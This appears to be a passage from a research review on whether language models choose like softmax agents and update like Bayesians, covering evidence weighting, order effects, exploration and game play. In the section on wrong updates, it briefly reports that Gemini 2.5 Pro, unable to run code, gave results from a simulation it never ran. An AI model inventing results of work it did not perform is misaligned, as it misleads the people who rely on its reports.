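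Under softmax, the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available, so the most direct test is to add options. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes such a test on neural networks that assign a probability to each option in a list. The odds between the right answer and a fixed wrong one shifted as the list grew. Rajput and colleagues had already found the same shift in 299,463 calls to a hosted model, and the shift grew with the logarithm of the number of options.

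The network reads the whole list before it scores any option, so a new option can change the scores of the old ones even if the network ends in a softmax, as networks of this kind usually do. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) points out that software that compares the network's probabilities across calls, or acts when one passes a threshold, assumes that the rest of the list doesn't matter.

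To address Debreu's problem of duplicate options, *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) proposes a final layer that compares the network's internal representations of the options and discounts near-copies. If an option and its copy have identical representations, adding the copy takes no probability from the other options. Unlike McFadden's nested logit, the layer doesn't require anyone to group the options in advance.

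### Softmax over tokens and softmax over options

At each step of writing, a language model gives every token v a score z(v) and picks it with probability

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ_w exp(z(w)/T)

where T is the sampling temperature. According to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), T = 1 leaves the learned distribution as it is, and T = 0 always produces the most likely token. The formula is a softmax with β = 1/T, but the scores express how well a token continues the text.

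If a model answers with a single letter, its token scores determine how often it picks each option at a given sampling temperature T. A model that answers A 73% of the time at T = 1 does so 88% of the time at T = 0.5. This is a softmax over the options' values only if the gap between the two scores is proportional to the gap in value. Token sampling resembles softmax choice even less if the model reasons first, because the randomness then affects hundreds of reasoning tokens, and the final letter usually just states the conclusion.

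Foster removed the game to test whether random tokens lead to random choices. The models had to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned at T = 1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies. Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also always chose it, and GPT-6 Luna did in all but 6 of 960 replies. Raising the temperature made Qwen3.8's immediate answers less extreme, but none of the open-weight models matched the requested probabilities at any setting.

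When the models could see their past choices, their mistakes became more regular. When asked for a 50–50 mix, Gemma 4 produced exactly five of each letter in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, whereas independent choices would produce this balance in about 12. With a tool that returned random numbers, the models' average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce.

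A fitted β can also be finite when the model's output is not random. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a softmax to choices made at a temperature of zero across 240 dilemmas. The noise in the fit represents features of the dilemmas that the researchers left out, as in McFadden's model of households. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), changing the temperature hardly affected the average preferences fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with correlations above 0.99 between settings. Neither result shows that the models compute utilities.

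### How much evidence a belief is worth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, varied the amount of evidence behind an estimate. They gave language models the results of n coin tosses with a share π of heads, followed by m new tosses with a share κ. A Bayesian with a uniform prior then expects heads with probability

(nπ + mκ + 1) / (n + m + 2)

The effect of π divided by the effect of κ is n/m, so multiplying this ratio by m gives n, the number of new tosses that the old belief is worth. Li and colleagues measured the ratio in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first.

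The models saw 64 tosses either as a full record or as a summary, such as 48 heads and 16 tails. A Bayesian would give either one the same weight as 64 new tosses. The models gave the record the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary the weight of between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Qwen3.8-27B gave the record the weight of 38 tosses and the summary the weight of 151.

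This difference may not show in the current estimate. In six of the models, the researchers selected cases where the record and the summary led to nearly the same estimate, then added 16 tosses. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary, and in Qwen3-32B the two moved by similar amounts.

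Reasoning largely removed the error. When Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses came as a summary or as a record. When a model miscounted, its answer matched the wrong count, which is good evidence that the written numbers determined the answer. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

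Li and colleagues propose that the models store an estimate without the evidence for it, and determine how firm it is by rereading the text each time. They tested this by adding a pattern to a model's internal activity that changed its prediction as a different record of tosses would. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12% of the change survived 16 new tosses, compared with 42% when a real record produced it. The added change persisted through an unrelated passage of the same length. These results go beyond showing that the model behaves as if the proposal were true, although the researchers haven't found the circuits involved. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture, the added change lasted about as well as one produced by a real record.

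### Wrong priors and wrong updates

A model can reach a wrong posterior from a wrong prior, a wrong likelihood or a faulty calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, isolated the calculation by giving models the prior and the likelihoods. The models had to use up to six experiments to identify a protein as one of eight kinds. Each kind had an invented name and randomly generated properties, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training.

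Without reasoning, all five open-weight models calculated badly. Their final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it a probability that was much too high or too low. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6 35B came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program's performance. They applied Bayes' rule correctly in their written work, and their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors.

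In a harder version, the likelihoods had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it reported results from a simulation it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working program and came close to the correct posterior. The updating here is an explicit calculation in text or code, which doesn't show that the network updates this way when it answers immediately.

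Filbry and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. An agent that gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 will pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that can return at most 1. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every model broke each tested rule in more than half of the cases. When they asked the questions within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. The models therefore apply the rules of probability to numbers already in the conversation but don't keep one set of beliefs across conversations.

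In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models broadly follow Bayes' rule and err mainly because their priors are poor. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *BayesBench*, which tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on sequences of 100 coin tosses. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

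A strong Beta prior centred on one half could explain the smaller models' behaviour. Overshooting is harder to explain, because a Bayesian estimate based on this kind of prior never goes beyond the observed frequency. A model that overshoots must have a more unusual prior or be updating incorrectly.

Gupta and colleagues also found that observed tosses influenced the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on how the model's beliefs are measured. The probability that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the next outcome followed a record of 64 tosses but hardly responded to a stated rate, while its explicit estimates did the reverse. An experimenter who used only one of these measures could easily misjudge the prior.

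Another approach compares a model's posterior with the one implied by its own stated prior and likelihoods. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude updated accurately by this measure in a replication of a study on people. But the models often gave extreme answers, and in a related experiment 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite. An infinite ratio makes the posterior 100% for any prior between 0 and 1, so it hardly tests how a model combines its prior and likelihoods.

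Instructions can also change how a model updates its beliefs. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' beliefs correlated moderately with Bayesian posteriors, and errors remained even when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule. When the prompt specified a rule that gives too much weight to evidence, the models overreacted by about the amount the rule predicts. An updating rule fitted to a model's answers may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model's own tendencies.

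### The order of the evidence

Several recent models fail the reordering test. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among otherwise neutral items. In four of the models tested, including Qwen3 with and without reasoning, the evidence had more influence when it came first. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for estimating an unknown function. Reordering the evidence changed the language model's result but not the Gaussian process's. The language model's confidence also sometimes fell as evidence accumulated.

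Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, traced the effect to positional encoding, which represents each token's place in a transformer's input. They intervened on positions and trained networks with different encodings, so their evidence concerns the mechanism. They also found that the models' predictions were closer to Bayesian ones than to the raw observed frequencies, especially when data were scarce. As the title suggests, a model can be roughly Bayesian on average over many orders and still depart from Bayes' rule in any one of them.

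Earlier evidence came from tests of the martingale property, which requires that an agent not expect its beliefs to move in a known direction. In 2024, Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this property in three experiments, and that the models' uncertainty did not fall with more data as it should. They concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. The results rule out exact Bayesian updating in those models, but a test of behaviour can't identify what the models do instead.

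*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to reasoning. It measures whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which resembles confirmation bias. However, the score does not separate errors in the prior from errors in the update. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to claims that are true 60% of the time, good evidence will on average lower its belief, even if it updates perfectly.

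### From beliefs to choices

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of models that had to learn a user's tastes. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. Qiu and colleagues had trained one version of Gemma 2 9B to copy the recommendations of a Bayesian program, including its reasonable mistakes in early rounds, and another version on the flights that users preferred.

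The Bayesian-taught model agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other trained model. The untrained model's agreement was close to the 33% expected from guessing. This comparison favours the model trained to copy the program, but other results also suggest that it resembles the program. Reordering the evidence didn't significantly change either trained model's accuracy. When the Bayesian-taught model was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last, as expected from a softmax over expected utility.

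Tsvilodub and colleagues could read estimates of the user's tastes from the middle layers of both trained models. To test whether the models used these estimates, the researchers replaced them with others and checked whether the recommendations changed exactly when they should have. The Bayesian-taught model scored 77% on this test, while the other scored 52%, close to chance. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

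Feeding the decoded beliefs into an ordinary expected-utility calculation also raised agreement with the Bayesian program, from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-taught model and from 69% to 78% for the other. The second model evidently encoded more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. These experiments support part of a Bayesian mechanism, in which beliefs influence choices, but they don't show that the network applies Bayes' rule step by step.

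Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, deliberately test only whether models answer as if they held a single belief about each case. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

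For a decision that a rational agent should take when its belief exceeds a threshold τ, one version of their model assumes

log odds of acting = a + b [log odds of z − log odds of τ]

The number b works like an inverse temperature, but it multiplies a difference in log odds. An ordinary softmax would multiply a difference in expected utility, which is proportional to z − τ.

The most capable models were highly predictable. Given two cases with different answers, the fitted beliefs usually ranked them correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Predictions remained accurate for types of decision, and even whole settings, not used in fitting. Weaker models were much noisier. Allowing two hidden beliefs instead of one didn't improve the predictions. These results are unusually strong evidence for an as-if model, but a language model can act consistently on a belief it formed badly.

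Accurate beliefs don't guarantee accurate predictions either. When Samanta and colleagues asked models to infer a user's type from film ratings, larger models did so more accurately but still couldn't reliably predict the user's rating of another film.

### Exploration

Language-model agents tend to explore too little, and asking them to reason helps less with exploration than with beliefs. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models that chose which experiments to run stayed close to earlier choices and avoided uncertain options, and reasoning strengthened this tendency. The models often wrote that they intended to explore, but this had no measurable relation to how novel or rare their choices were. Giving them a tool that estimated uncertainty moved their choices about halfway towards those of statistical methods that prioritize uncertain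 options.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated 50 tasks, choosing between a better and a worse agent for each. By the end of most runs, nearly all the tasks were going to one agent, sometimes the worse one. A standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty mostly chose the better agent and occasionally checked the other. Both studies describe behaviour, and several mechanisms could produce this early commitment.

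In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) fitted a delta rule with softmax choice to the behavior of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 in two-armed bandit games. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds under each of four sampling settings. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, the models still usually settled on one. At a temperature of zero, they chose the same arm in at least 80% of rounds in at least 90% of games. When one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models mostly found the better arm but rarely tried the other again.

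The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.33, and β was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed, in every setting but one. They interpret this as genuine determinism, but with β capped at 5, softmax can predict more switching than some agents showed. If rewards count as 0 or 1, an arm that gives a reward 25% of the time has a value of about 0.25, and an arm the agent has never tried has a value of zero. Softmax at β = 5 would still choose the untried arm 22% of the time, whereas DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only about 3% of failures at a temperature of zero.

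To match this, β would have to be about 14, or the models would need a habit of repeating their last choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that includes such a habit might fit better, the same problem Tuzsus and colleagues warned about. The fit therefore usefully describes rigid behaviour but is weak evidence that the models learn values and apply a softmax to them.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated gathering evidence from using it. In their task, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, while some buttons are temporarily unavailable, and then names the 90% button. An optimal player is right 67.8% of the time. People averaged about 61%, and GPT-5 mini, one of the best models, did about as well.

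Across eight models, longer reasoning reduced losses from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from gathering it badly fell by only 3.0 points. Every model gathered evidence less well than people did, though several used it at least as well. In the case the researchers examined, models used more tokens to choose a test than to give the final answer, so too little reasoning doesn't easily explain the gap.

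Guiomar and colleagues fit a softmax in which the value of each button is the logarithm of its posterior probability, adjusted for imperfect memory and other biases. With perfect memory and no bias, an agent with β = 1 chooses each button with a probability equal to its posterior probability. The fitted model reproduces behaviour well. Activity inside gpt-oss-20b correlates with the beliefs the fitted model predicts, which suggests a mechanism but does not establish it.

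Two studies from 2025 found similar weaknesses. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* reports that reasoning led models to deliberately test uncertain options as much as humans did when payoffs were stable, but not when payoffs drifted. In *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro explored better than an agent that chose at random.

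Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, offer an explanation based on a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. In the models they studied, information about uncertainty appeared in early layers, while information about how many further discoveries an element might allow appeared in later layers. They suggest that the models settle on a choice before using the later information. But Tsvilodub and colleagues found that information can be present in a network without affecting its choices, so testing this explanation requires changing the information and observing whether the models' choices change.

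Further training can reduce the problem. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) identify three faults: settling too early on the best option found so far, repeating options that appear often in the prompt, and failing to act on correct reasoning. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning. In bandit problems and tic-tac-toe, this increased exploration and narrowed the gap between reasoning and action. The results do not show that the models learned to make Bayesian estimates of uncertainty.

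### Games and quantal response

Foster's game is a stronger test of softmax because theory limits what softmax can explain at any β. A row player chooses Top or Bottom and a column player chooses Left or Right. The row player wins 8 for Top and Left, 2 for Bottom and Right, and 1 otherwise. The column player wins 2 for Top and Right or for Bottom and Left, and 1 otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time.

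With reasoning, all six models chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time, close to the 96% that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt found in people. Quantal response equilibrium, in which players apply a softmax to correct expectations about each other, also predicts that the large prize attracts the row player, as it attracted Ann in her game with Bob. The equations are the same as in that game, except that 8q replaces 5q and q is now the probability of Left. Solved for different values of β, they never give a probability of Top above about 85%. At a low β the row player makes too many mistakes, and at a high β the column player avoids Left, which makes Top less attractive. So noisy choice with correct expectations can't explain the models' behaviour. A player who expected Left and Right equally often would choose Top, since it would earn 4.5 on average, compared with 1.5 for Bottom.

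The models' written reasoning suggests another explanation, that they worked out the correct probabilities but failed to choose according to them. In a sample of replies, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium but had to pick one action.

Averages can hide the effect of the order in which actions are listed. In a version with a top prize of 2 instead of 8, neither action is better in equilibrium, and Gemma 4 as row player chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the model chose each one exactly 50% of the time. Someone who saw only that average would conclude that β was zero, although the model's choices were completely predictable from the order.

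Fitted values of β also depend on the payoffs the researcher enters. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits quantal response models to choices in a bluffing game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its payoff formula for the bluffing game includes a bonus for bluffing that the actual game did not include. The study therefore treats β as a summary of how sharply choices respond to that formula. This is at most an as-if use of β.

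Foster's random-number tool helped in the game only when models chose to use it. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the top prize was 2 but only 7% when the prize was larger. An opponent who had learned the habits of Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used the tool in most decisions, and Foster found no statistically clear way to exploit them.
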